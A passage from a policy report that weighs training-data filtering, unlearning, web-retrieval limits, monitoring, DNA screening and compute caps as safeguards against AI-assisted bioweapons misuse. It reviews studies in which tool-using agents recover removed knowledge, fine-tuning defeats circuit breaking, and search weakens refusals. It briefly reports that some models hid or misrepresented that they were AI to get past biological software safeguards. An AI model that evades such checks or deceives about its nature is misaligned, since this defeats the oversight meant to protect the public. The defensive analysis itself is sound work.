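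Several companies say they filter training data for safety, and Rathi and Radford describe basic filtering as common among leading developers. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed public statements from companies including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and found no precise account of what any of them had removed, how much, how they had done it or how well it had worked. OpenAI has since said it removed roughly half of the biology data for gpt-oss, with little apparent effect on test scores.

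In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic also ran experiments that filtered out documents related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi and Radford cite this work as further evidence that document filtering effectively suppresses such knowledge. Such experiments don't show what a company did to the models it sells.

Developers of specialised biological models have been more specific about what they leave out. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants, animals and people. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Outsiders mostly have to infer from test scores what knowledge a filter removed from a commercial chatbot, and a refusal can look like ignorance in such tests.

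### Why the retrieval view favours filtering for open-weight models

A knowledge filter needs no enforcement, unlike refusals and account reviews, because its effect is in the parameters that the user downloads. If misuse uplift comes from retrieving known procedures, filtering also targets the source of that uplift.

In case A of the simple model of uplift, users mainly need help finding a procedure. If someone runs an open-weight model without web access, and the model knows the procedure half the time, the uplift is 0.02. A perfect filter reduces this to zero, and a filter that halves the model's chance of knowing the procedure reduces it to 0.01. If the model can also search the web, a perfect filter reduces uplift only from 0.03 to 0.02. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use hazardous information they were given.

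Users can switch models, so a filter is most valuable on a model that would otherwise know more than any existing open-weight model. It becomes less valuable when a competitor releases an equally knowledgeable model without a filter.

The case for filtering is weaker for hosted models, whose developers can rely on refusals. Filtering would still be a backup, since a user who got past the refusals could extract less. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a hosted model could lack dual-use knowledge by default and retrieve it from a separate database only for trusted users. That would avoid some of the harm to legitimate science, but it depends on controlling access, which is impossible once the model and the database are public.

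Filtering helps much less if uplift comes from adapting procedures, as in case B. Researchers judge a filter partly by how well it preserves general ability, which a model needs to adapt procedures.

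## Whether tool-using agents can find removed knowledge again

Filtering and unlearning change what a model has stored, but an agent also uses what it reads during a task. If it can search the web, it may find the procedure its developer removed.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a general version of this objection in *UnUnlearning* (2024), before web-browsing agents were common. They argued that even perfect removal, which leaves a model behaving exactly as if it had never seen the material, doesn't control what the model does. Language models can carry out tasks they first meet in a prompt (in-context learning), so if someone puts the missing knowledge into the context, the model acts as though it had never lost it. Real methods can't do better than perfect removal, so they have the same problem.

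### The tiger and the zebra

Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this with a small world of animals. Its six basic facts, or "axioms", are ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Concepts built from these are "theorems". Anything with an ear, an eye and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger from a model. The model still has all the concepts needed to rebuild it, because it uses them to reason about cats and zebras. A user can restore the concept in one sentence by writing that a tiger is a big, striped cat. The developer could prevent this by removing "striped" as well, but then the model could no longer reason about zebras. Dangerous subjects present the same problem, since the chemistry a model needs for school essays overlaps with the chemistry of explosives.

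The paper is a conceptual argument and contains no experiments. In its example, the user supplies the missing sentence and so must already know what a tiger is. A malicious user in that position already has the procedure and needs at most help adapting it. This matches case B of the simple model of uplift, where removing knowledge did little anyway. The objection matters most for filtering when the user doesn't have the procedure, so the model has to derive it from what remains or a search tool has to find it.

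### Deriving it from what remains

A few features completely define a tiger, which makes derivation look easy in the example. But a model can't work out from those features how much a tiger weighs or how long its pregnancy lasts. People had to measure those things, and a model that has never seen the figures can only estimate them. Known procedures are full of measured details like these, so a model would have trouble deriving the procedures from general knowledge.

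The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* showed little sign of working out the removed knowledge, since they scored close to guessing when the answer options were hidden. But they were weak by current standards. Maiwald and colleagues' protein models made up for some of what was removed by generalising from related proteins, and stronger language models may do the same with text.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they suspect the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that a filter misses, or from a few examples that a search tool adds to its context. Their models were too small to show whether this happens.

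A developer would also struggle to check in advance whether a model can derive the removed knowledge. Shumailov and colleagues point out that it is hard to predict what a model can infer by combining harmless facts. Searching the training data for leftover documents on the forbidden subject would not reveal what the model can infer, so the developer would have to test the finished model on whole problems.

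Looking up a procedure demands much less of a model than working it out, because the model mainly has to recognise the right page and understand it. The page also contains the measured details. For known procedures, search is therefore the more serious threat to filtering.

### An exam with the answer on the page

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use text on dangerous subjects when it was provided. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts in their collection of proxy biology papers. Each question had to be one that an expert could answer from memory and that non-experts would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The model saw only the question in the closed-book version and also saw the abstract in the open-book version.

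Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when they had the abstract. Filtering had removed the facts without damaging the models' ability to read about them.

Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text, often kept models from answering correctly even when the answer was in the passage. It also worked on filtered models, so a developer could use filtering to limit what a model recalls and add circuit breaking to limit what it can use from text it reads. The drawback is that a vaccine researcher who pastes in the same passage may get no useful help either.

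No defence held when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the open-book test. Fine-tuning can undo circuit breaking, and the abstract then supplies the fact. Filtering's main strength is its resistance to fine-tuning, but that helps little here because the model no longer has to relearn anything.

The open-book test shows that a filtered model can use the right page, but it doesn't test whether the model can find that page. The researchers chose the source, cut it down to one paragraph, and designed the questions to be trivial for a reader who had that paragraph. An agent helping with a real procedure would have to choose among many pages and combine long documents that may disagree. An abstract also summarises a study's findings and usually leaves out most of the method.

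### The reply that users can search for themselves

O'Brien and colleagues answer the objection in a footnote. They write that if a search tool can find the harmful information, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model probably offers limited uplift. In terms of the simple model, they expect the user's own chance of finding the information (h) to be high whenever the agent's chance (r) is high.

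This reply makes filtering harder to defend. Filters mostly remove public text, because language models learn mostly from public text. If an agent's help with finding a procedure is harmless because the procedure is public, then a model that recites the same procedure from memory is harmless too, and there is little reason to filter the procedure out of its training data. The reply also conflicts with the retrieval view, on which help with finding public material can give real uplift.

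One defense of filtering is that stored knowledge gives more uplift than search, but nobody has measured the difference for dangerous procedures. The claim is plausible because a model learns from an enormous number of documents, including some that have since disappeared from the web, and can answer a vague question without anyone having to think of a search term.

Evidence from the uplift trials is mixed. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, ordinary search was often enough for cell culture, but on the computer-based biology problems, novices with models did much better than those with only the internet. Both groups could search the same web, so the models in that trial helped even though the information was online. The gain could have come from the models' stored knowledge or from their reasoning ability, so a filtered model with a search tool might have helped less.

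### What an agent adds to a search

An agent searches faster than a person. This probably matters more for people who would otherwise give up after an evening of poor results than for serious attackers, since someone prepared to spend months on a project can spend a week reading.

Patience is less of a substitute for skill in judging sources and combining scattered information. A novice who finds conflicting versions of a recipe may not know which to trust, or may not notice that a step missing from one page appears on another. Models may not do this reliably either. In UK AISI's plasmid tests, they were better at finding the right sequences than at putting them together.

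Those models still had their background knowledge. A filtered model might search less well because it may not know which terms to use. The model trained with the "strong" filter in *Deep Ignorance*, for instance, had seldom seen the subject's technical terms used together. Similarly, a baking assistant that had never read about sourdough wouldn't know to search for "levain". This handicap may not last long, because the first decent page on sourdough would contain the word and the assistant could use it in its next search.

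Spotting errors may stay difficult for longer. Rathi and Radford found that some answers from their medically filtered models were mostly coherent but completely false. One model listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. A model this ignorant could miss the errors in a bad page, and a novice relying on it would miss them too.

The filtered models could still roughly distinguish medical text from other text. When Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier to detect medical text from the models' internal activity, it did almost as well with filtered models as with unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But the filtered models were worse at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another. An agent built on such a model could probably find pages on the right general subject but might choose badly among them.

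Searching can also improve an answer, because an agent can copy a quantity from the original instead of relying on memory, which might be wrong. For some well-documented procedures, filtering could therefore lead an agent to use an accurate source in place of a flawed memory.

### Knowledge that search cannot reach

Some practical knowledge isn't on the web, so an agent limited to web pages can't find it. One test in the gpt-oss study covers tacit knowledge, and Wallace and colleagues note that finding some of the answers may require tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field.

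This supports filtering less than it might seem to. Knowledge that nobody ever wrote down was never in the training documents, so there was nothing to filter out. Filtering has a lasting effect when it removes material that a search can't reach, such as a deleted web page or a book that isn't available online. Nobody has published an estimate of how much dangerous knowledge is in such material.

### Experiments that gave unlearned models search tools

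As of October 2026, no published study appears to have compared a model filtered to remove dangerous knowledge with an unfiltered model when both have the same live web search. Two studies from 2026 come close and reach conflicting results, but they used unlearning instead of filtering and tested harmless facts.

In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) made small Qwen models unlearn facts about famous people and the Harry Potter books, then connected the models to tools including web search and document retrieval. The table shows how much of the supposedly forgotten information the models reproduced after unlearning with one common method. Lower scores mean better forgetting.

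| Subject and model | Original, no tools | Unlearned, no tools | Original, with tools | Unlearned, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous people, 4 billion parameters | 57.7 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 68.6 |
| Harry Potter, 4 billion parameters | 37.9 | 9.7 | 43.3 | 29.8 |
| Harry Potter, 7 billion parameters | 17.7 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 32.9 |

Tools cancelled between half and three-quarters of the effect of unlearning. Unlearning lowered the score for famous people by about 13 points without tools, but by only 6 with them. For Harry Potter, tools shrank the effect from about 28 points to 13.5 in the smaller model and from about 8 to 2 in the larger one.

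Unlearned models also generally used tools more often than the original models did when asked about the forgotten subjects. This is direct evidence that an agent can compensate for lost knowledge by searching more.

Chen and colleagues then trained the unlearned models not to search for the removed knowledge. In simulated searches, a model gained one point for safely declining and lost half a point for suspicious tool use and two points for revealing the answer. This lowered the scores with tools to 47.5 for famous people, and to 15.8 and 22.4 for Harry Potter. All three were still higher than the same unlearned models scored without tools. The researchers acknowledge that the training only partly closes the gap, and that a model may still leak information when a tool returns it plainly.

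Almost anyone can look up facts about these subjects, such as a film star's birthplace, in seconds, so the agents recovered a lot of information but gave users hardly any uplift. A dangerous procedure scattered across obscure sources might be harder for an agent to recover, but more valuable to the user if the agent succeeds. Unlearning may also leave traces that a retrieved page can reactivate. Because a filtered model has less to reactivate, the tools might have helped it less, although the open-book test suggests that it would still use a good page well.

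Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*. They used invented authors, so no model could have learned about them elsewhere, and a fixed collection of 800 local web pages instead of the live web. Across two 8-billion-parameter models and three unlearning methods, adding search lowered the average score on forgotten facts from 29.7 to 12.9. It also lowered the score on facts the models were supposed to keep, from 34.9 to 17.3.

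The search tool halved the score on permitted facts, so it was probably malfunctioning, and the lower score on forgotten facts is weak evidence of how well unlearning survives search. Between 24% and 58% of one model's answers were empty. The other model nearly always searched after two of the three unlearning methods, but still answered badly. Lin and colleagues suggest that unlearning had altered its beliefs, which then clashed with what it read. They couldn't test this properly because they never gave the search tool to the original models, which might have done just as badly.

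It is also unclear whether the collection contained the forgotten facts. The paper describes it as holding records for all 200 authors, but one caption states that the stored pages contain no record of the author to be forgotten. Lin and colleagues warn that the low scores on permitted facts limit what anyone can conclude about recovery through tools.

Their results with stored memory may be more useful because agents often keep notes from earlier work. Giving the models such notes raised the score on forgotten facts in five of six cases. For one of the two models, the unlearning method that had looked best without memory or tools looked worst once the agent had both. A developer who tests only the model's own recall could therefore choose the wrong method.

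gpt-oss is closer to the real situation. OpenAI reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o, and then Wallace and colleagues trained the resulting model to browse. But they had no unfiltered version of gpt-oss to compare it with, and the filtering had little visible effect on biology scores even before anyone considered browsing. The study can't show how much browsing restores when there was so little missing.

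A better experiment would compare a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, testing each with and without live search on harmless procedures that are hard to find. It would also need a group of people with only a search engine, so that researchers could measure how much the agent helps beyond ordinary search, as well as how much it recovers.

### How much searching would cancel a filter

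The simple model of uplift shows what has to happen for search to make filtering useless. In case A, filtering sets w, the chance that the model supplies the procedure from stored knowledge, to 0, which cuts the uplift from 0.03 to 0.02. But if the agent searches harder and r rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the user's chance of having the procedure is:

s = 1 − (1 − 0.2)(1 − 0)(1 − 0.75) = 0.8

This is the same as without the filter, so filtering has gained nothing.

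Filtering could raise the success rate of searches from 0.5 to 0.75. For example, before filtering, a model might already know the procedure half the time and search the other half, succeeding in half of those searches, for an overall success rate of 75%. After filtering, it has to search every time. If it finds every procedure it used to know and still finds half of the others, its overall success rate remains 75%. Search fully offsets the filter only if it can find everything the filter removed.

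The next table varies that assumption. The percentages are invented, like the rest of case A.

| After filtering, search finds | r | Uplift | Share of uplift that filtering removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of procedures the model used to know, 50% of others | 0.50 | 0.020 | 33% |
| 80% of procedures the model used to know, 50% of others | 0.65 | 0.026 | 13% |
| 100% of procedures the model used to know, 50% of others | 0.75 | 0.030 | 0% |
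| 70% of procedures the model used to know, 40% of others | 0.55 | 0.022 | 27% |

The last row represents an agent whose ignorance makes it worse at searching in general, so the filter keeps most of its modest benefit. Which row is most realistic depends on how much of the removed text is still online and how badly a filtered model searches. For public procedures, much of the text is probably still online, since models learned them largely from the web. Search ability after filtering could differ greatly between a small experimental model and a large commercial one.

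The same arithmetic applies to the reply about users' own searches. Suppose the procedure is easy to find, so the user's own search succeeds 60% of the time instead of 20%. The uplift in case A is then 0.015, whether there is no filter or there is a filter and the agent fully compensates by searching. If the reply is right, there is less uplift to worry about, but filtering still doesn't reduce it.

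On the retrieval view, filtering ranks high because it removes a source of procedures. But the more uplift comes from public procedures, the more easily an agent with web access can replace what filtering removed. Filtering may need to be combined with limits on web retrieval to rank above a reasoning cap.

### Hosted models

A hosted model's searches pass through its developer's systems, so the developer can see what the agent looks for and reads. Filtering indirectly helps with this monitoring because the model has to search for a removed procedure or work it out, instead of reciting it in a short answer.

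Rathi and Radford accept that capable models may relearn a subject from a few retrieved examples, but they expect such a model to write out much more of its reasoning about the subject first. That would give the classifiers monitoring it more evidence of what the user wants. This argument depends on the written reasoning reflecting what the model is doing and on the developer checking it.

The final answer passes through the same output filter whether the procedure came from memory or the web. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) tested such a filter on eight models whose knowledge had not been removed. On average, harmful requests succeeded 24.6% of the time without web retrieval and 46.4% when the models worked as search agents. The filter reduced these rates to 3.6% and 5.1%, but its false alarm rate was higher for the agents (21–25%) than without retrieval (7–9%).

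Shumailov and colleagues also conclude that developers need to filter requests and responses, though they expect filtering to be imperfect because the meaning of a request depends on its context. They add that a malicious user can learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing.

For hosted models, the objection shows that removing knowledge isn't enough, but removal is still useful as a second layer behind refusals. Circuit breaking could add a third, because ordinary users can't retrain a hosted model unless the company sells fine-tuning. Legitimate researchers could still have access to the knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. They think the developer could make the complete version fairly efficiently by training the removed material back into the filtered model.

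### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can't see the searches or check the answers. Chen and colleagues studied this situation, in which a developer releases an unlearned model and someone else chooses its prompts and tools. Their training against searching builds some protection into the model itself, but they assume the attacker doesn't retrain it. Anyone with the model's parameters could do so, and in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments no defence survived retraining combined with supplied text.

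Filtering still works fully when someone uses the model without a search tool. With web access, its benefit depends on what is online. If a procedure is public and easy to find, filtering probably achieves little, although the user may not have needed the model either. Filtering should help more when the procedure is not online, or is so scattered that an agent without background knowledge can't piece it together. The developer of an open-weight model can't control the search tool, so filtering such a model is most worthwhile when the removed knowledge is hard to find.

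## Limiting what models can retrieve from the web

Removing dangerous information from a hosted model may achieve little if the model can look it up on the web. Turning off web access would prevent this, but it would also make the model worse at almost every subject that depends on recent information. Narrower limits are meant to block only the dangerous material.

In the simple model of uplift, limits on web retrieval work better alongside filtering. Suppose that in case A a limit halves the chance that the web supplies the procedure, from 0.5 to 0.25. Uplift then falls from 0.02 to 0.01 for a filtered model, but only from 0.03 to 0.025 for an unfiltered one, because the unfiltered model often has the procedure stored anyway.

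### From request to answer

Suppose a company doesn't want its AI agent to help anyone make sourdough. A user asks how to get the sharp taste of bakery bread at home. The agent writes a search query, perhaps "tangy bread without packet yeast", and a search engine returns a list of links. The agent opens one, which adds the page's text to its context. The page contains the word "starter", which the agent uses in its next query. After several rounds, it writes an answer.

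The developer of a hosted model can check each search query, restrict which sites the model may open, check each page before the model reads it, or examine the whole series of searches.

### Checking the query

A query check stops the agent before it has found anything. It can also detect intentions that the user's request left vague, because an agent often has to be specific to get useful results. For example, an agent asked for sharp-tasting bread would mention sourdough by its second query, even if the user hadn't.

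Without such a check, the model itself has to decide not to search, and many sometimes search anyway. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* tested 11 models on harmful requests with an optional search tool. Ten searched on at least 5% of the requests, and six on at least 26.7%.

A check on a model's search queries misses those that look harmless. If the check is meant to block searches for sourdough recipes, the query "tangy bread without packet yeast" could come from someone who has run out of yeast, but it may still lead to a sourdough recipe. A stricter check would catch this query but would also block people studying gluten intolerance or the history of baking.

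Even a small error rate adds up over a long research task. Suppose, for illustration, that a check wrongly blocks 1% of harmless queries. If an agent runs 40 harmless searches for a virologist, there is about a 33% chance that the check blocks at least one. The virologist may not notice, because the agent may just leave something out of its report. An agent that reported blocked searches would be more useful to honest researchers, but it would also show malicious users where the limits are.

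### Restricting the sites

A developer can block particular sites or allow only approved ones. Blocking takes little effort and hardly affects honest users, but it misses every copy of a page on unlisted sites. In OpenAI's gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues blocked the model from websites with test answers. This was much easier than blocking a dangerous procedure, because the researchers knew which tests they were protecting.

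An approved list excludes unknown sites by default, but reputable sites can also contain dangerous material. On the retrieval view, the danger comes from known procedures, and scientists publish many of their procedures in journals. Most of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed in the final stage of training were scientific papers. A list that included the major journals would therefore allow much of the material that a knowledge filter removes, while excluding the small laboratory websites and new preprints that honest researchers also need.

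A much smaller list of permitted sources, such as an encyclopedia alone, would contain fewer complete procedures, but a research agent limited to it could do little more than read an encyclopedia.

### Checking the page

A page check examines the text after the agent fetches it but before the model reads it, so a developer can withhold individual pages while keeping most of a site available.

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* tests this approach on 1,405 real web pages related to 320 harmful requests, which ranged from fraud to dangerous substances. Llama Guard 3, a general-purpose safety classifier, flagged only 39.4% of the pages that directly helped with the harmful request. It also flagged 18.8% of the pages that argued against the request, such as safety warnings. A classifier trained on one dangerous subject might do better.

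The protection from a 39.4% detection rate depends on how many pages contain the procedure. If only one does, the check has about a 39% chance of blocking it. If three do, and detections are independent, the chance of blocking all of them is only 6%. With five, it is below 1%. Real copies often share wording, so a classifier may catch or miss them together, but a widely published procedure will still be harder to block. A page check therefore works best on obscure procedures. Users are also least likely to find these alone, so an agent that finds them gives the most uplift.

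The researchers then had the classifier judge the request and the page together. It flagged 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of the 488 harmless ones. When they replaced the harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarise the page, the detection rate fell to 35.0%. The classifier relied mainly on the request, so it gives much less protection when the user's purpose isn't visible.

That is also easier on honest researchers, because a vaccine scientist who asks for a summary will usually get one. A stricter check that looked only at the page would treat the scientist and a malicious user identically, since both want the same text.

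### Watching the whole sequence

Each step of a dangerous project can look ordinary. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* gives the example of a scientific agent that retrieves a paper, summarises a dataset, writes a script, queries a database and suggests an experiment. The article argues that developers should monitor the agent's evolving plan instead of judging one output at a time. It recommends recording the original goal, changes to the plan, the sources the agent opens, every tool use and any request for more access.

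Agents are easier to monitor for misuse than ordinary chatbots, because a plan and a list of 40 searches contain more evidence of the user's purpose than a single question. A monitor could detect that an agent asked to review food-safety research has begun collecting instructions for a particular fermentation. But it covers only its own company's logs, so it misses work split among several services. It may also flag the pattern only after the agent has read most of what the user needs.

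Honest researchers lose some privacy under this monitoring. A drug company's searches can reveal what it plans to develop, and a system that treats ordinary biomedical questions as suspicious may push people towards services with less oversight. The article suggests keeping records for a limited time and restricting who can read them. It doesn't report any test of how often sequence monitoring catches misuse or interrupts legitimate work.

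Developers' public descriptions of their safeguards focus more on requests, answers and user accounts than on the search process. The article's outline of the Frontier Model Forum's safeguards includes input and output monitoring, abuse detection, verified access and restrictions on specialised biological tools, but not limits on web search. Systems that monitor whole conversations may also cover search queries and retrieved pages. The Forum acknowledges that many of the safeguards it describes need more research into how well they work.

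### Models refuse less once they can search

Besides keeping out procedures, limits on retrieval may also help preserve a model's refusals. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, found that models became less likely to refuse harmful requests when they could look things up. The researchers tested four small open-weight models and GPT-4o-mini without search, with Wikipedia, and with two different agents that searched the open web. In some tests they also told the agents to consider safety before writing a query and after writing an answer.

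These are the average refusal rates of the five models on two sets of harmful requests:

| Access | XSTest | XSTest, with safety instructions | SafeArena | SafeArena, with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 97% | Not tested | 84% | Not tested |
| Wikipedia | 80% | 85% | 63% | 72% |
| Open web, first agent | 78% | 86% | 61% | 70% |
| Open web, second agent | 83% | 87% | 60% | 75% |

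The safety instructions restored between about a third and two-thirds of the lost refusals. Restricting the agents to Wikipedia instead of the open web made little difference. A list of approved sites may keep a procedure out of the model's context, but it apparently doesn't stop search from weakening refusals.

Yu and colleagues also varied how much one of the models retrieved. A single document caused most of the decline in refusals, and four rounds of searches with ten documents each lowered them only slightly more. Better search results didn't make the problem worse. The researchers suggest that an agent told to retrieve and answer may focus on completing the task and give less weight to whether it should. Their tests covered prejudice and general harms, and most of the models were small, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for a current commercial agent asked about biology.

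*Relevance as a Vulnerability* adds evidence about which pages cause the problem. On a scale from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance), the answers of eight open-weight models averaged:

| What the model read | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.80 |
| A page on an unrelated subject | 1.72 |
| A relevant page that opposed the harmful act | 2.25 |
| A relevant page that helped with it | 2.91 |

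Even relevant safety warnings made the answers more harmful. In one case, a model that had refused to write a bomb threat wrote one when given a page of emergency instructions for fire wardens, though the page contained no example of such a threat. The researchers found that the harmful details in such answers often came from the model's stored knowledge, which the page's subject seemed to have activated.

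Part of the problem would remain even if a page check removed every dangerous document. Filtering training data should help with that part, since a page can't prompt a model to recall details it never learned. Separating fetching from answering also helps somewhat. When models fetched the page in response to a harmless instruction and saw the harmful request only afterwards, average harmfulness fell from 2.66 to 2.44, still well above the 1.80 without any page.

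The effect was much smaller in most commercial models. Pages opposing the harmful act raised scores by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude model, but by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. All of these models are now old. For hosted models with strong refusal training, the procedures an agent can find may be a bigger concern than weaker refusals.

### A database for trusted users

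Filtered models can still use dangerous information when someone supplies it, as the open-book test showed. This is a weakness in an open-weight model, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that the developer of a hosted model could use it to control who gets the information. They propose putting dual-use knowledge in databases that the model can search only when working for a trusted user.

In such a system, the developer would first filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data and store the removed documents in a separate database. Ordinary software would check a user's account before letting the model search that database to answer a question. A vetted vaccine researcher would get an answer based on the restricted papers, while anyone else would get an answer from the model alone, which was not trained on them.

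Keeping sensitive documents in a separate store that only vetted users can search has advantages over training a model to refuse to discuss what it knows. A clever prompt may get around refusal training, but it can't extract a document the model has never been given, and it can't change the account check, which runs outside the conversation. The developer can also add or withdraw documents without retraining the model, give different users access to different parts, and record who retrieved what. Someone with a stolen account could still get in, as with any vetted-user programme.

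The proposal appears only in a footnote in *Deep Ignorance*, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't build or test it. The open-book test gave the model a single relevant paragraph, but a virologist would need the model to compare dozens of long papers, and it might do that badly with no background in virology. If so, trusted users would do better with the complete version that Rathi and Radford suggest offering them.

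The database also restricts only the developer's own copy of the documents. If the same papers are on the open web and the public version of the model can browse, an untrusted user can retrieve them through the model. The developer could reduce this problem by also applying its training-data filter to web pages. But the *Deep Ignorance* filter would also block harmless pages, such as the news report on oil prices that mentioned a Covid variant.

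### When the user chooses the search tool

None of these limits work on an open-weight model that users run themselves, because they decide which search engine to connect, whether to check the pages and whether to keep logs. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra says that safeguards nobody can remove would be ideal, but that it is unclear whether researchers will ever achieve them. Even if a model's refusals were permanent, the user could still replace a limited search tool, because it is separate software.

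The owners of websites and databases can try to keep agents out, but this is difficult if they can't tell who is visiting. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards built into biological software were ineffective against current agents, largely because several leading models hid or misrepresented that they were AI. An owner who wants to restrict access probably has to verify the person or institution behind the request.

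### Restricting sensitive data at its source

If a dataset's owner shares it only with verified researchers, no search tool can retrieve it, including one attached to an open-weight model. Guerra told Axios that drug companies already keep much of their biological data private, and that she is more concerned about open data and tools, including those from universities. She proposes tiers of access, with the most easily misused datasets available only to legitimate scientists.

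Biosecurity researchers have proposed sorting pathogen data into five levels by how much each type would help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities. Each level would have its own technical restrictions, and the great majority of biological data would remain open. The proposal mainly targets data used to train specialised biological models. If misuse uplift comes from retrieving known procedures, the larger concern is written procedures, many of them in papers that libraries and websites have already copied. Tiered access can restrict new material much more easily than material already in circulation.

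Restricting material at its source also changes more of the simple model than limiting one company's agent does. Suppose that in case A the owners withdraw a procedure from the web completely. Neither the user's own search nor the agent's can then find it (h = r = 0), but a model trained before the withdrawal can still supply it half the time. The user's chance of success falls from 0.04 to 0.025 with that model, and from 0.01 to zero without AI. The old model is then the only source, so it still gives an uplift of 0.025. If the model had been filtered, the chance of success with AI would also be zero. Filtering an open-weight model is therefore worth more when other people are restricting the same material at its source.

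Tiered access can slow science, because researchers have to apply for data they could previously download. As with vetted-user programmes, this is hardest on people without an institution and on urgent work. Existing managed-access systems for human genome data show that research can continue under such rules. But those systems protect donors' privacy, and leaking one person's genome does less damage than leaking a dangerous procedure that anyone can then copy.

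### Screening DNA orders

A user who has found and adapted a procedure still has to carry it out. In biology, that may mean ordering synthetic DNA. The company that makes it can compare the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

In the simple model, screening lowers e, the chance of carrying out the procedure. If it halves e, it halves the uplift in both case A and case B, from 0.03 to 0.015. Unlike limits on retrieval, screening works equally well whether the model helped the user find the procedure or adapt it. It has no effect on cyberattacks or on biological work that doesn't require ordered DNA.

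Screening against a list is best suited to the misuse that the retrieval view describes, because someone following a known procedure is likely to order a known sequence. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists won't be enough once people can easily design new organisms, though it judges this considerably beyond current AI systems. Specialised tools can already produce parts of such designs. They can design new proteins and predict how genetic changes will affect an organism, according to the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026).

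Screening also depends on suppliers taking part. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, calls screening a major gap in US controls because existing frameworks improve it for federally funded research but don't bind the whole industry. The weaknesses it lists include suppliers that don't screen and orders split into fragments. Screening causes some delay and paperwork for honest laboratories, mostly those working on organisms similar to the ones on the list.

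### Information controls in RAND's strategy

Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) favoured combining controls on AI models with controls such as DNA screening. RAND (2026) sets out a more detailed combination of nine measures in the strategy that Guerra's team published in August:

| Purpose | Number of measures | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open-weight models and managed access to sensitive AI systems, among others |
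| Screening materials | 1 | Checks on products and customers for the ingredients of biological weapons |
| Detecting misuse | 2 | Real-time monitoring of AI use, and sharing warning signs between companies and governments |
| Deterring attacks | 3 | Early warning, tracing an attack to its source, and rapid response to outbreaks |

Only three of the nine restrict information or AI tools. RAND expects controls on information and materials to work best against individuals with few resources or little expertise. Well-funded groups and states can get around these controls, so the strategy relies more on convincing those attackers that they would be caught or that the attack would fail.

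This supports the retrieval view's preference for information controls for novices, who depend most on help finding procedures. But the strategy isn't designed mainly around novices. According to a RAND (2026) podcast, it addresses attacks at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. Few lone amateurs could attempt an attack that large, so information controls would probably deserve a larger place in a strategy for smaller attacks.

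The detection measures address a weakness of sequence monitoring, that each company sees only part of what a user does. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary of RAND's report, describes someone who tries several AI models, contacts several DNA suppliers and buys materials from separate sellers. Each company sees something ambiguous, but their combined records could form a recognisable pattern. To combine them, companies would have to share information about their customers, most of them innocent, and no organisation could run such a system alone. Someone using an open-weight model on a private computer would leave no AI records to share, though orders for DNA and other materials could still reveal the project.

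RAND warns that some of the nine measures will take years to build and test, and that several lose their effectiveness if only the United States adopts them. Limits on a hosted agent's searches can start sooner, because the company that runs the agent can introduce them on its own.

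## Capping general reasoning ability

Unlike the other three safeguards, a reasoning cap limits a model on every subject. A developer could apply the cap during training, while the model works on a task, or when deciding who may use the model.

### What a cap could limit

A cap on training compute limits how many calculations a developer may use to train a model. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and they need expensive, specialised chips, so large training runs are easier to police than ideas or software. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and monitoring those above 10²². OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the agreement would forbid training another model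 on that scale.

Other proposals set the limit much higher. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare four proposals with a specific figure, and the highest, 10²⁷, is a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly because, as they concede, nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

A company could also cap each task by stopping a model's written reasoning after a set length or stopping an agent after a set time. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare limit processing speed, the stricter one to 10¹⁹ operations per second. That is the combined speed of about 10,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip. One person's conversation needs a tiny fraction of it, so such a limit would constrain data centres without affecting an individual user.

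The simplest way to cap reasoning ability is to withhold the strongest models. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

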